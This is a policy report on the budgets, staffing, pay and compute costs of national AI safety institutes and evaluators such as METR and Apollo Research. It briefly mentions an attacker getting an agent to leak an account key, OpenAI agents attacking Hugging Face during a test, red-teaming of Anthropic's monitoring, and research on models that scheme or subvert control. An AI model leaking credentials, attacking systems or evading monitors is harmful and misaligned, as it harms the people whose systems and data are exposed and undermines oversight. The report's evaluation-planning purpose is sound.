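South Korea opened its institute in November 2024 within the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a large public laboratory. The country's AI Basic Act gives such an institute a legal basis, which the American centre lacks. There is no confirmed figure for the South Korean institute's budget or staff.

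Singapore took a similar route in May 2024, when it gave the role of national institute to the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, according to AISI Japan's overview of the international network. The centre provides tools for testing language models and has led joint tests of models in several languages with the British institute, so it qualifies for the released-model level.

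Singapore's budget is usually quoted as S$10 million a year, about US$7.5 million at a rough 2024 rate of US$0.75 (own calculation). This figure is unconfirmed, and whether it covers only the institute's evaluation work or all the research at the Digital Trust Centre is unclear. If it covers all the research, the evaluation team could have much less. The university may also provide offices, administration and computing power that the figure leaves out.

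Japan's Cabinet Office groups Singapore, Canada and South Korea together as countries that rely on open-source tools, practical guidance and the research community. It contrasts them with Britain and the United States, which build testing capacity inside government. The grouping fits Canada's budget well, but it is weaker evidence about South Korea because the Cabinet Office gives no figures to support it.

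### The six institutes side by side

The Cabinet Office's plan also contains staff figures for the two largest institutes. It lists more than 200 employees at the British institute in September 2025, about 90 of them specialists, and a target of 300. For the American centre, it lists about 30 employees and a target of 80, based on information from 2024. The table combines these figures with the budgets, using Britain's 2025/26 budget to match the year of its headcount.

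| Institute | Yearly money | Staff | Technical staff | Money per head | Money per million of GDP | Level reached | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | £66 million ($86 million) | Over 200 | About 90; now over 100 | Up to £330,000 ($429,000) | £23 | Pre-release | Budget 2025/26; staff September 2025 |
| United States | $10 million | About 30 | Unpublished | $333,000 | $0.3 | Pre-release | 2024 |
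| Canada | C$10 million (US$7 million), five-year average | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unknown | C$3 | Released-model | November 2024 |
| Japan | ¥380 million ($2.5 million), then ¥8.8 billion ($59 million) | 31, some part-time | Unpublished | Not meaningful | ¥0.6, then ¥14 | Review | Budgets fiscal 2024 and 2025; staff April 2026 |
| South Korea | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unknown | Unknown | Unclear | – |
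| Singapore | S$10 million (US$7.5 million), unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unknown | S$14, if the budget is right | Released-model | Undated |

(Levels: own assessment. Money per head and per million of GDP: own calculation, using rounded 2024 GDP of £2.9 trillion, $29 trillion, C$3.1 trillion, ¥610 trillion and S$730 billion.)

The comparison between Britain and the United States is the most reliable, because both figures are for annual funding and both institutes test models themselves. With the headcounts in the table, the British institute has about 1.3 times as much money per employee as the American one (own calculation), compared with up to 1.9 times based on Transformer's ratios.

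The American figure is still uncertain because the headcount is old. If, as Transformer wrote, the British institute has about 200 people and more than three times the American staff, the American centre has at most 67. Its current $15 million, including the loan, would then come to between $224,000 per person with 67 staff and $500,000 with 30 (own calculation). Each institute therefore plausibly has a few hundred thousand dollars per employee, much of it for things other than pay.

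Canada's place in the table depends on whether we count all its funding or only what the government keeps for its own office and projects. The government keeps about US$3.2 million a year, and the American centre, which does its testing itself, has about three times as much (own calculation). Canada's total funding averages C$10 million a year, which looks close to the American appropriation.

Most comparisons with Japan are unreliable because the budgets cover different or unstated periods. The Cabinet Office compares Japan's ¥380 million, which is one supplementary budget, with Britain's initial £100 million, which had no stated period and is 53 times as large. Using Britain's 2025/26 budget instead reduces the multiple to 35, and also replacing the ¥380 million with the ¥8.8 billion reduces it to 1.5 (own calculation, at the Cabinet Office's rate of ¥200 to the pound). The multiple of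 35 is the best guide to the institute's position before the expansion. The multiple after the expansion is not yet known, because the government has not published how many years the ¥8.8 billion must last.

Spending per employee is misleading for the same reason. Dividing Japan's two sums by 31 employees gives ¥12 million ($82,000) or ¥284 million ($1.9 million) per person (own calculation). The first figure is too low to cover a specialist's full cost, probably because other bodies pay some of the staff. The second is mostly spending on contracts and equipment.

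Ranking the countries by spending as a share of GDP changes their order. Britain still comes first, the United States comes last, and Singapore would be well ahead of Canada if its S$10 million figure is correct. Share of GDP is a reasonable measure of political priority, but it doesn't work for setting a budget, because a test costs about the same whether the country running it has five million people or 300 million. A state with a GDP of $50 billion would spend about $1.1 million a year at the British share and $17,000 at the American one (own calculation), which would not pay for a single researcher.

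Smaller states may learn most from comparing the American and Japanese institutes, which have both had about 30 people. The American centre tested frontier models before release with a staff that size, while Japan's institute could not yet run its own evaluations. The American centre had about four times as much money ($10 million against $2.5 million), agreements with the leading developers, most of which are American, and a parent body that specialises in measurement. Japan's 31 staff included part-timers and had to produce guidance for a dozen ministries and many industries. Thirty staff can therefore be enough for pre-release testing, but only if most of them are employed to test models.

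## How many staff does a unit need, and what do they cost?

A unit that covers only one kind of risk, such as hacking, could manage with fewer people than the American centre's 30 or so. About four full-time posts could be enough at the review level, eight at the released-model level and 15 at the pre-release level (own estimate). At British government rates, pay and pensions for the technical posts would cost about £0.4 million, £0.8 million and £1.4 million a year respectively ($0.5 million, $1.0 million and $1.8 million; own calculation). It may be hard to find people who will work for those rates.

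### The jobs an evaluation needs

Every unit needs an evaluation lead, who chooses the questions, decides when a result is good enough to report and answers for it afterwards. The AI Security Institute's *Misuse Red Team* vacancy (2026) divides technical work between research scientists, who design the experiments and are responsible for the conclusions, and research engineers, who build the systems that run the experiments. In a small unit, the lead has to do much of the scientist's job. The lead should hold a full-time government post, because a contractor can't take responsibility for advice to a minister.

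The engineers do most of the daily work. METR, a non-profit evaluator in Berkeley, California, describes this work in its job advertisement *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*. Its engineers connect a new model to the software that lets it act as an agent, run it on the tasks, trace faults through the logs and look for errors in the transcripts. They also draw the graphs, help write the report and keep in touch with the developer. A contractor can build a test environment, but the unit's own engineers must know it well enough to tell whether a poor result comes from a weak model or a broken test.

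A statistician works out how many tasks and attempts an evaluation needs and how certain the result is. Most of this work comes at the beginning and end, so a small unit could share the post with a university or the national statistics office.

The unit also needs a subject expert for each risk. For hacking, the national cyber security agency could lend someone who already has a security clearance. The unit can hire a biologist by the day to write marking schemes, but it needs someone available to answer when the minister asks a follow-up question a month later.

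A security engineer is easy to leave out of a small budget. METR (2026) reports that one of its researchers ran AI agents on a personal cloud server, through an app written largely by AI. A fault in the app switched off the login check. An attacker found the server, got an agent to reveal the key to METR's account with a model developer, and used about $600,000 worth of model credits over three weeks. METR's staff did not notice because heavy usage was normal, and the key had no spending limit. Two months later, hackers probed METR's public systems while one of those systems could have exposed data from sensitive models. METR believes the hackers never reached the data. It has since hired a security lead, planned to add a full-time security engineer and bought more help from an outside firm.

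The stolen key gave access only to public models, so a unit at the released-model level runs the same risk. It could share a security engineer with its host agency, but a unit that holds developers' secrets should have its own.

Finally, the unit needs someone to turn the results into advice. A ministry official is a better choice than a consultant, because this person needs to know what the ministry is about to decide. The host can usually provide payroll, procurement and legal help. Apollo Research, a London-based evaluator founded in 2023, did not advertise for its first full-time lawyer until the end of 2025, in *Apollo Research AI safety evals is hiring across evals*.

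### The smallest headcount at each level

The table gives full-time posts for a unit that covers one kind of risk (own estimate).

| Role | Review level | Released-model level | Pre-release level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation lead | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Engineers and research scientists | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Statistician | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Subject expert | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Security engineer | From the host | 0.5 | 1 |
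| Policy adviser | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Operations | From the host | 1 | 2 |
| **Total** | **4** | **8** | **15** |

At the review level, the engineer should have run evaluations before, because someone who has never tried to bring out a model's full ability will struggle to notice when a developer has made little effort to do so.

The released-model level needs three engineers: one to build tasks, one to run them and one to check the transcripts. With only two, one resignation would leave the remaining engineer checking their own work.

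The pre-release level needs twice as many because the developer sets the dates, so the unit can't postpone a test when an engineer is ill or busy with another model. Somebody also has to prepare the next set of tasks in the meantime. The second policy adviser deals with developers. At either testing level, covering each further risk would require another subject expert and one or two more engineers.

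### How much small evaluators get done

METR had 20 employees in early 2024 and had already worked with OpenAI, Anthropic and the British government, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reported that it had about 30 by April 2026. METR's staff page in November listed 25 technical and seven operations staff, plus leadership and policy teams.

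METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes METR's work between March and June 2026. METR published a risk assessment of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. For that assessment, one researcher spent weeks working inside Anthropic trying to defeat its monitoring software. METR also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release, reviewed companies' own risk assessments and gave away Hawk, its software for running large numbers of tests.

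Apollo Research had about 36 staff in mid-2026, 27 of them technical. It studies whether models scheme, meaning covertly pursue goals their developers did not intend. Its *Scheming research* page lists 16 contributions to developers' system cards between August 2024 and July 2026, or one every six or seven weeks (own calculation). Twelve were for OpenAI, three for Anthropic and one for Meta. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment in one of the 16, on Claude Opus 4.6.

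Far fewer than 27 people probably did this testing, because Apollo also develops a commercial product for monitoring AI agents, and Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) ranks evaluations second to basic research on scheming. A small team can therefore test new models regularly if it keeps to one subject and reuses its tests.

Two recent arrangements give a better idea of how many people one assignment takes. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR researchers nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own employees have, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. In November Apollo agreed to put six people inside OpenAI for four months. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* lists the four claims they will examine, including that training did not encourage models to subvert their developer's control and that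 monitoring would detect the reasoning behind any attempt. The Apollo assignment comes to two person-years of work for four claims about one company (own calculation).

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks such teams are too small. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and notes that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. He is probably right about audits, and a unit with six engineers could not supervise a developer either. But it could test one model for one risk, which is a much smaller job.

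The estimate of 15 staff is still somewhat low. METR had 20 people in 2024, though many of them were inventing methods that a new unit can now use. A government that wants to test models for several risks before release will probably need closer to 30 people, the size of the American centre.

### What the staff earn

The British institute's vacancy, which closed on 30 September 2026, lists five pay levels. Each combines a base salary with a "technical allowance", and the employer contributes 28.97% of the base salary alone to a pension.

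| Level | Total pay | Technical allowance | Pay plus employer's pension contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000–75,000 | £25,150–35,150 | £77,000–87,000 ($100,000–113,000) |
| 4 | £85,000–95,000 | £37,645–47,645 | £99,000–109,000 ($128,000–141,000) |
| 5 | £105,000–115,000 | £43,380–53,380 | £123,000–133,000 ($160,000–173,000) |
| 6 | £125,000–135,000 | £50,395–60,395 | £147,000–157,000 ($191,000–204,000) |
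| 7 | £145,000 | £70,395 | £167,000 ($217,000) |

(Last column: own calculation, before payroll tax, premises and equipment.)

This pay is generous for the British public sector. The Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, has offered £57,000–62,000 for a permanent post involving high-level security vetting, less than the lowest level in the table. But the pay in the table has not kept up with prices. An advertisement from April 2025, copied on the job site Jobijoba, gives the same totals. Base salaries have risen since then, by 12% at level 3, but an equal cut in pounds to the allowance has offset the increase (own calculation).

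METR offers salaries of $286,000–503,000, so its lowest is about one and a half times the British institute's highest (own calculation). Private companies pay similar sums. Mechanize, an AI company in San Francisco, offered software engineers $300,000–400,000 plus bonuses in an advertisement in Hanania's *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*. One advertisement is weak evidence about the whole industry, and the largest developers also pay in shares. The highest salary on the American government's general pay scale was about $195,000 in 2025.

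The institute's total pay is 1.6 to 2.0 times its base salaries. For a smaller state with lower wages, that ratio may be a more useful guide than salaries in London and Berkeley. A state that pays €50,000 for an equivalent grade might start with €80,000–100,000 for an evaluator (own calculation). It would have to offer more to anyone who could work remotely for an American company.

The budget depends heavily on whether the unit pays British or METR salaries. The table below shows the cost of the technical posts, including the security engineer, at the middle of British level 5 pay with pension (£128,000) and at the middle of METR's range without benefits ($394,500).

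| Level of unit | Technical posts | British pay and pension | METR salaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review | 3 | £0.38 million ($0.50 million) | $1.2 million |
| Released-model | 6 | £0.77 million ($1.0 million) | $2.4 million |
| Pre-release | 11 | £1.4 million ($1.8 million) | $4.3 million |

(Own calculation.)

The British figure is about $166,000 per post, less than half the $350,000 all-in cost that the Institute for Progress uses for the American centre.

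### How governments compete for staff

Britain relies mainly on a pay exemption. The AI Security Institute advertises the job outside the civil service's usual pay framework for digital and data specialists, on the grounds that it needs deep expertise in frontier AI. The institute tells applicants that the allowance is ordinary salary. The allowance makes up between two fifths and half of total pay, so without it the institute would be offering a senior researcher about £75,000.

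Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, supported more money for the American centre at a July 2026 hearing. He said that testing experts were even harder to recruit than other government staff and called for short "tours of duty", FedScoop reported. People may accept lower pay for two years but not for a whole career. However, a unit with three engineers on two-year terms has to replace all three every two years, and each one leaves with knowledge of the tests. Staggered terms and a permanent lead would help.

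Secondments let a specialist keep their old employer's salary and pension. The British institute takes some staff this way, and Japan plans to borrow officials from other ministries. Secondment works well for subject experts from a security agency or university, but less well for people from AI companies, who should not test their own employer's models.

A post at a university, as in Singapore, or at a research institute, as in Canada, also avoids the civil service pay scale. Researchers in such posts can publish and keep an academic career, but a minister has less say over what they work on.

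Interesting work can make up for some of the pay gap. The British institute offers early access to several frontier models, plenty of computing power and the freedom to publish. A new unit in a small state can't promise the early access or the computing power, so it may have to rely more on pay.

Recruiting abroad gives a unit more candidates. The British institute may hire technical staff of any nationality, but security vetting limits the work they can do. The two lower clearances usually require two years' residence in Britain, and the highest usually requires ten. A small state with similar rules could hire engineers from anywhere and leave the most sensitive work to experts seconded from its security agency.

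### Is the shortage one of people or money?

METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, says the problem is finding talent. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, citing Business Insider, reported in September 2026 that METR had struggled to hire enough researchers despite raising substantial funding. It had around 35 employees and had added only about 15 people in two and a half years. It has since secured commitments of about $71 million over six months, or about $2 million per employee (own calculation).

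This is good evidence that an organisation can't quickly hire senior evaluators just by spending more, although METR has unusual needs. Its best-known test, which measures the length of the tasks models can complete, is almost too easy for current models, and it needs people who can invent a replacement. METR also reported "strong interest from candidates" in June, so it seems to have enough applicants but too few who meet its standard. A unit that mainly runs existing tests could accept a wider range of engineers.

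According to its *18-month update* (2024), Apollo Research had a different experience early on. It hired five people in six months and got its first choice every time, even though it described its salaries as uncompetitive. It wanted more money to hire more people and keep them, and fundraising was taking up its leaders' time. In CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, also saw money as the problem, specifically who would pay for outside evaluators. That doesn't contradict Barnes's complaint about hiring.

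The evidence for government units is indirect, because the institutes' vacancy and turnover rates do not appear to be public. Some of their difficulties have little to do with pay, such as the abrupt removal of the American centre's head in April. Transformer suggests that a firm legal basis might help the centre attract talent.

The talent shortage probably matters most at the pre-release level, where a government competes with METR and the developers for the same few people. In August 2026, for example, METR borrowed a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, for an investigation, and by November METR listed him as staff. At the other two levels, a government that can pay well above its normal pay scale should be able to hire competent engineers and train them (own assessment).

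### Can automation reduce the number of staff?

Evaluators already leave part of their work to software. Apollo reported in 2024 that language models had substantially sped up building and running its tests. At least one government unit uses METR's Hawk, so it doesn't have to write its own system. METR found in 2026 that AI agents could finish software projects that take experts days or weeks, as long as the results were easy to check. Much of an evaluation engineer's work is of this kind.

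METR borrowed the Redwood researcher to help investigate an incident in July 2026, in which OpenAI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. Three people carried out the work for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), spending six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 long transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files to examine. This was far too much to read, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents that they called "often-unreliable".

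The investigators used about $400,000 in free model credits, more than the full annual cost of a post at the American centre. Automation therefore lets a small team do work that would otherwise need many more people, but it moves much of the cost from salaries to compute.

Using AI agents also creates work, because someone has to check what they report. METR had a key stolen after nobody properly checked an app that AI had written. Neither METR nor Apollo has cut staff as tools have improved. METR has kept hiring because it wants to run many more evaluations, and run them faster.

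Automation would reduce a minimal unit's headcount even less, because the unit's size depends on the range of skills it needs rather than the number of tests it runs. Automation might let two engineers do the work of three at the released-model level, but the unit would then have nobody to spare when one left.

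## How much does it cost to run the tests?

A small unit could test ten models a year for hacking ability for about $18,000 in model fees if it stops every attempt at 2.5 million tokens. With a limit of 50 million tokens, the same programme could cost up to $355,000 (own calculation, explained below). The larger sum is about a third of the cost of a released-model unit's technical staff at British government pay.

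### The arithmetic

The cost of testing one model is a simple product:

tasks × attempts per task × tokens per attempt × price per token

Written tests cost little to run. Asking 200 chemistry questions five times each, at 3,000 tokens per answer, produces 3 million tokens. Anthropic's *Pricing* page lists $20 per million tokens for text generated by its Opus 5.5 model, so the whole test would cost about $60 (own calculation).

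Agents use far more tokens because the model keeps no memory between steps. After each command, the software running the agent sends the model the whole history of the attempt and the new result. If that history averages 65,000 tokens, an attempt with 750 steps uses almost 50 million tokens (own calculation). The model writes only a small part of this, and most of the rest is text it has already processed.

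Developers charge much less for this reused text because they have stored the results of processing it earlier. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic charges $4 per million tokens for ordinary input and $0.20 for reused input. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI charges $10 and $1, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026).

The table shows how this affects the price of an agent's attempt if 96 of every 100 tokens are reused input, three are new input and one is output.

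| Model | New input, stored for reuse | Reused input | Output | Average price | Attempt of 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $5.00 | $0.20 | $20 | $0.54 | $27 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $10.00 | $0.20 | $40 | $0.89 | $45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $12.50 | $1.00 | $50 | $1.84 | $92 |

(Prices per million tokens, late 2026. Last two columns: own calculation.)

Without the discount for reuse, the Opus 5.5 attempt would cost $208, nearly eight times as much (own calculation). A unit that multiplies its token budget by the list price will therefore ask for far too much money. But if the unit's software sends the history in a form that the developer can't match to the stored version, the unit will have to pay the higher price.

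Actual costs are consistent with this estimate. In March 2026, the AI Security Institute's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported an average cost of about $10 per attempt and a maximum below $60, with a limit of 50 million tokens per attempt. The average is low partly because an attempt can end as soon as the model succeeds, so dividing $10 by 50 million would understate the price per token. The maximum is a better check. Anthropic charged $5 for input and $25 for output for Opus 4.6, according to The Decoder. At those prices and the same mix, 50 million tokens would cost $46 (own calculation).

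The formula leaves out the tokens used to grade answers and search transcripts, and the attempts the unit makes while tuning its prompts and debugging.

### How many tokens does a model need?

Until late 2025, evaluators could keep token budgets low with little effect on results, because most models soon stopped making progress. The AI Security Institute and Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, each ran some of their private hacking tasks on models released before and during November 2025. The institute allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 steps. But they found that the recent models benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual, and about 8% of the institute's tasks took between 10 million and 50 million tokens to solve.

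The success rate rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled, so each gain cost twice as much as the one before. For example, going from 25 million to 50 million tokens costs ten times as much as going from 2.5 million to 5 million. The study covered only hacking, and the institute says its samples were too small to give precise success rates.

The number of tokens also depends on how long the task would take a person. In *More compute, more capability*, the institute compared the two across 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own hacking tasks. For each task, it took the cheapest success by any model. The tokens needed followed a power law:

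tokens ∝ (human time)ᵇ, with b between about 0.7 and 1.0

The institute also gives rough totals of thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour and billions for a week. From a minute to an hour, the total rises roughly a thousandfold, but the formula implies an increase of only 18 to 60 times (own calculation). The institute describes this part of the work as forthcoming, so the full paper may explain the difference.

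One of its larger tests is a better guide for planning. "The Last Ones" is a simulated company network that an expert would need about 20 hours to break into and steal its data. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens, or 1.5 million per hour of human work (own calculation). At that rate, a task that takes a person 40 hours would need at least 60 million tokens. The figure could be much higher, since one model used up to a billion tokens on a software project that would take an engineer weeks.

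More tokens help more in some subjects than in others. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five public benchmarks, with five attempts per task in each of two conditions. The model could try again in both conditions, but was told whether its answer was right in only one. The table compares scores at the upper end of the usual token budget with scores at the study's much larger budget.

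| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| TerminalBench | Software | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench (hard questions) | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

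The gains on software tasks are small because evaluators already use large budgets for them. The mathematics result is uncertain because it comes from only 12 tasks. In the institute's earlier results for 71 hacking tasks, McFadyen and colleagues also found that all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens, so even tests with that budget don't measure how good a model can get.

*Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) is less favourable to large budgets, finding that ten leading models stopped improving as their attempts got longer. That study left out methods that shorten an agent's history, whereas the AI Security Institute used one that replaces older steps with a summary when the history gets too long. This difference may explain much of the disagreement.

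*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) is closer to the institute's findings. Four agent systems kept improving between 100,000 and 100 million tokens, but at the largest budgets, fresh attempts would have helped more than continuing. A unit that can afford 500 million tokens on one task may therefore do better with ten attempts of 50 million tokens each than with one long attempt.

A small unit can cheaply check whether its token limit is too low by raising it on a few tasks. If the scores barely change, as happened in medicine, the unit can keep the lower limit for the rest. For hacking tasks, it should expect to need tens of millions of tokens per attempt.

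### How a cheap test can miss a dangerous ability

Suppose the ministry from the first section, which is worried about hospital networks, pays for a test with 2.5 million tokens per attempt. On a network like The Last Ones, every model would fail. The unit might report that no model can break in, even though a criminal could buy the necessary 30 million tokens for about $16 to $55 at the average prices above (own calculation).

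A low token limit cuts off the longest tasks first, and those are often the most worrying. The AI Security Institute measures a model's time horizon, the length of task (in human time) that the model completes 80% of the time. For the best models on its hacking tasks, the horizon was about two hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Progress over the past year also looked about 60% faster at the higher limit, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. A unit that keeps the same low limit every year would increasingly underestimate new models.

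A unit can also miss an ability by making too few attempts. In *When Success Rates Mislead*, Irregular reports that a leading model managed to exploit a badly used encryption scheme in only 1.7% of attempts. Each attempt cost $3.81, so a success cost $224 on average, which a criminal who can try again without being caught may find cheap.

A unit that attempted this task five times would have a 92% chance of seeing no successes. It would need 175 attempts, costing about $670 (own calculation), to have a 95% chance of at least one success. A unit could afford that for one important task but not for a whole collection. Irregular suggests reporting the cost per success alongside the success rate and, for tasks the model never solved, how much the evaluator spent before giving up.

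Cost per success matters less when an attacker gets only one chance. A spy who would lose access to a target after a failed attempt needs a high success rate, however cheap the attempts are.

Developers often don't publish the information needed to judge their own tests. McFadyen and colleagues looked at 61 published sources of benchmark results, including system cards and leaderboards, and found that 42 gave no token limit. Even a unit at the review level should ask developers for the limit before it relies on a low score.

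### What a large set of tests costs

The best public record of testing costs comes from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a research project that compares AI agents under common conditions (Kapoor and Stroebl, 2025). The project's 21,730 attempts, with nine models on nine benchmarks, cost about $40,000, or about $1.84 each (own calculation).

The average hides large differences. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, gives the cost of running one agent once through all the tasks in each of seven of these benchmarks:

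| Benchmark | Subject | Tasks | Median cost | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAU-bench Airline | Customer service | 50 | $22 | $180 |
| USACO | Programming contests | 307 | $56 | $276 |
| CoreBench Hard | Reproducing research | 45 | $66 | $510 |
| SciCode | Scientific programming | 65 | $67 | $625 |
| GAIA | General assistance | 165 | $140 | $2,829 |
| SWE-bench Verified (short version) | Software repair | 50 | $163 | $1,600 |
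| Online Mind2Web | Web navigation | 300 | $276 | $1,610 |

Testing one agent on all seven benchmarks would cost about $790 at the median prices and $7,630 at the highest (own calculation). The choice of model and surrounding software can affect the cost more than the choice of benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, the cost per task ranged from $0.08 to $32.

The expensive agents weren't always better. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) compares two agents on Online Mind2Web. One cost $1,577 and completed 40% of the tasks, while the other cost $171 and completed 42%. Kapoor and Stroebl also found that raising models' reasoning effort lowered their accuracy in most cases. A unit should therefore try a few cheap combinations of model settings and software before paying for a full test.

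These prices are a little out of date because many come from older models, and the highest GAIA figure doesn't include the discount for reused text. But the leaderboard's results mostly come from one attempt per task. Hugging Face estimates that eight attempts would raise the bill from $40,000 to about $320,000.

Tests in which an agent has to do scientific research cost even more. PaperBench requires an agent to reproduce 20 research papers from scratch. Testing one agent costs about $9,500, including $1,320 for a second model to grade the work. A minimal unit can leave such tests to others unless AI research is the risk it has chosen to cover.

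### A year of testing ten models

Suppose a released-model unit tests ten new models a year for hacking ability. It uses 71 tasks, as many as the British institute's collection, and runs each one five times, for 355 attempts per model. It pays an average of $1 per million tokens, which is between the prices of Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. It also spends as much on trial runs, faults and tuning as on the final tests.

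| | Limit of 2.5 million tokens | Limit of 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | $2.50 | $50 |
| One model, 355 attempts | $890 | $17,750 |
| Ten models | $8,900 | $177,500 |
| Ten models, with trial runs and tuning | $17,800 | $355,000 |

(Own calculation; the low-limit totals are rounded.)

The right-hand column is a maximum, because it assumes that every attempt uses all its tokens. At the AI Security Institute's average of $10 per attempt, the year's tests would cost $71,000, including trial runs and tuning (own calculation). The unit can't count on that average, because the institute measured it on a subset of its tasks and with older models. But the unit should expect to spend less than the maximum, unless its tasks are so hard that models rarely finish them.

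The unit could also use the high token limit only on tasks that a model fails with the low one. Suppose it first makes five attempts at every task with the low limit, and a model fails at 35 of the 71 tasks. The unit then makes two attempts at each of those 35 with the high limit. Testing one model would cost about $4,400 and testing ten would cost $44,000 before trial runs and tuning, a quarter of the full price (own calculation). However, two attempts give only a rough success rate on the hardest tasks and would miss most rare successes.

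Hugging Face writes that AI safety institutes now run out of money before they reach the technical limits of testing. That may be true of an institute that wants to cover every subject with many attempts. For one risk and ten models, even the high token budget costs less than the staff who run the tests, though each additional risk adds another token bill. Some developers also give evaluators free credits, but a unit that depends on these credits can't be sure of testing the models it chooses.

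### Renting hardware for open-weight models

A unit can test an open-weight model the same way as a closed one, by paying a company that runs it. This is usually the cheapest option. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) put the average cost per task in its general test of AI models at $0.04 for the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro, $0.99 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and $3.25 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

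Running the model on rented hardware costs more, but it lets the unit train the model further to remove its safeguards, as a criminal with the same download might. The unit can also keep its private tasks away from outside companies.

The size of the model determines how much hardware the unit needs. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes. The H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the model needs at least 13 chips. In practice, this means two servers with eight chips each, which leaves some memory for the text the model is processing.

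Hugging Face used a rate of $2.50 per chip and hour in April 2026 to convert computing time into dollars. This is an assumption about the market rather than a supplier's quotation, and actual rents may differ considerably. At that rate, the two servers would cost:

| Rental period | Cost |
|---|---|
| One day | $960 |
| Two weeks | $13,440 |
| Two weeks for each of four models | $53,760 |
| One year | $350,400 |

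(Own calculation.)

The unit pays this rent even when the chips are idle, so it should prepare its tests on a small model or through paid access, and rent the large servers only for the final attempts and any further training. A unit with access to a public supercomputer, as the British institute has, may not need to rent servers.

### What lowers the bill

A unit can save money by using optstop, a free tool from the AI Security Institute that can end testing early. A conventional test gives every task the same number of attempts, even if the model always succeeds at one and only sometimes at another. After each batch of results, optstop estimates the range in which the model's true success rate probably lies. It stops testing when that range is narrow enough or when more attempts no longer narrow it.

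In *Knowing When to Stop*, Pilditch (2026) tested the tool in nine settings with about 200 questions or writing exercises and ten attempts at each. It would have saved 57–97% of the attempts, 81% on average, and the scores hardly changed. When a model succeeds less than 1% of the time, the tool requires much more evidence before it stops, because a single success may be the most important result of the test.

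A small unit should expect to save less. Pilditch used question-and-answer and writing tests with about 2,000 attempts each, not long hacking tasks. The target margin of error was 2.5 percentage points either way. With a success rate of 50%, the margin is still more than 5 points after 355 attempts (own calculation), so the tool would rarely have a precise enough result to stop early. The institute's *Optimal stopping* also says that leaner tests offer smaller savings. The unit can try optstop without risk by running the full test and checking where the tool would have stopped.

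Using fewer tasks also saves money. Ndzomga suggests keeping only those that 30–70% of earlier agents solved, which cuts the number of tasks by 44–70%. The shorter test still ranks agents in nearly the same order, but it doesn't reliably predict their scores on the full test.

This method suits a leaderboard better than a safety test, because a minister needs to know whether a model can break into a network, not how it ranks against other models. It also drops the tasks that almost no earlier agent could solve, which are the most likely to reveal a new ability. A unit could use the short version for routine comparisons and run the hardest tasks on every important new model.

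A unit can also save money on written questions by accepting slower answers. Anthropic charges half price for large batches of requests that it can process when convenient. Batching is less practical for agents, which need each reply before they can take the next step.

### Will the tests get cheaper?

Token prices have fallen steeply for some models. Anthropic charged $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens for Opus 4.1. It charges $4 and $20 for Opus 5.5, a drop of 73% (own calculation). But a new model can cost more than its predecessor. GPT-6 Astra costs 2.5 times as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol.

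The number of tokens used per task also varies, which can offset a higher or lower price per token. At its highest setting, Astra used only a third as many tokens as GPT-5.6 Sol on Artificial Analysis's coding tasks, so each task cost just 15% more despite Astra's higher price per token. *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens* puts the cost of running Artificial Analysis's full set of tests at $1,498 for Opus 4.5 and $859 for GPT-5.1. The Decoder gives $2,486 and $2,304 for their successors, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, though changes to the tests may account for part of the increase.

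Lower prices also help attackers. Irregular points out that a task that costs $500 to solve today might cost $50 in a year. If a criminal can then afford ten times as many tokens, the unit has to raise its own token limit to measure what that criminal could do, and its tests cost as much as before.

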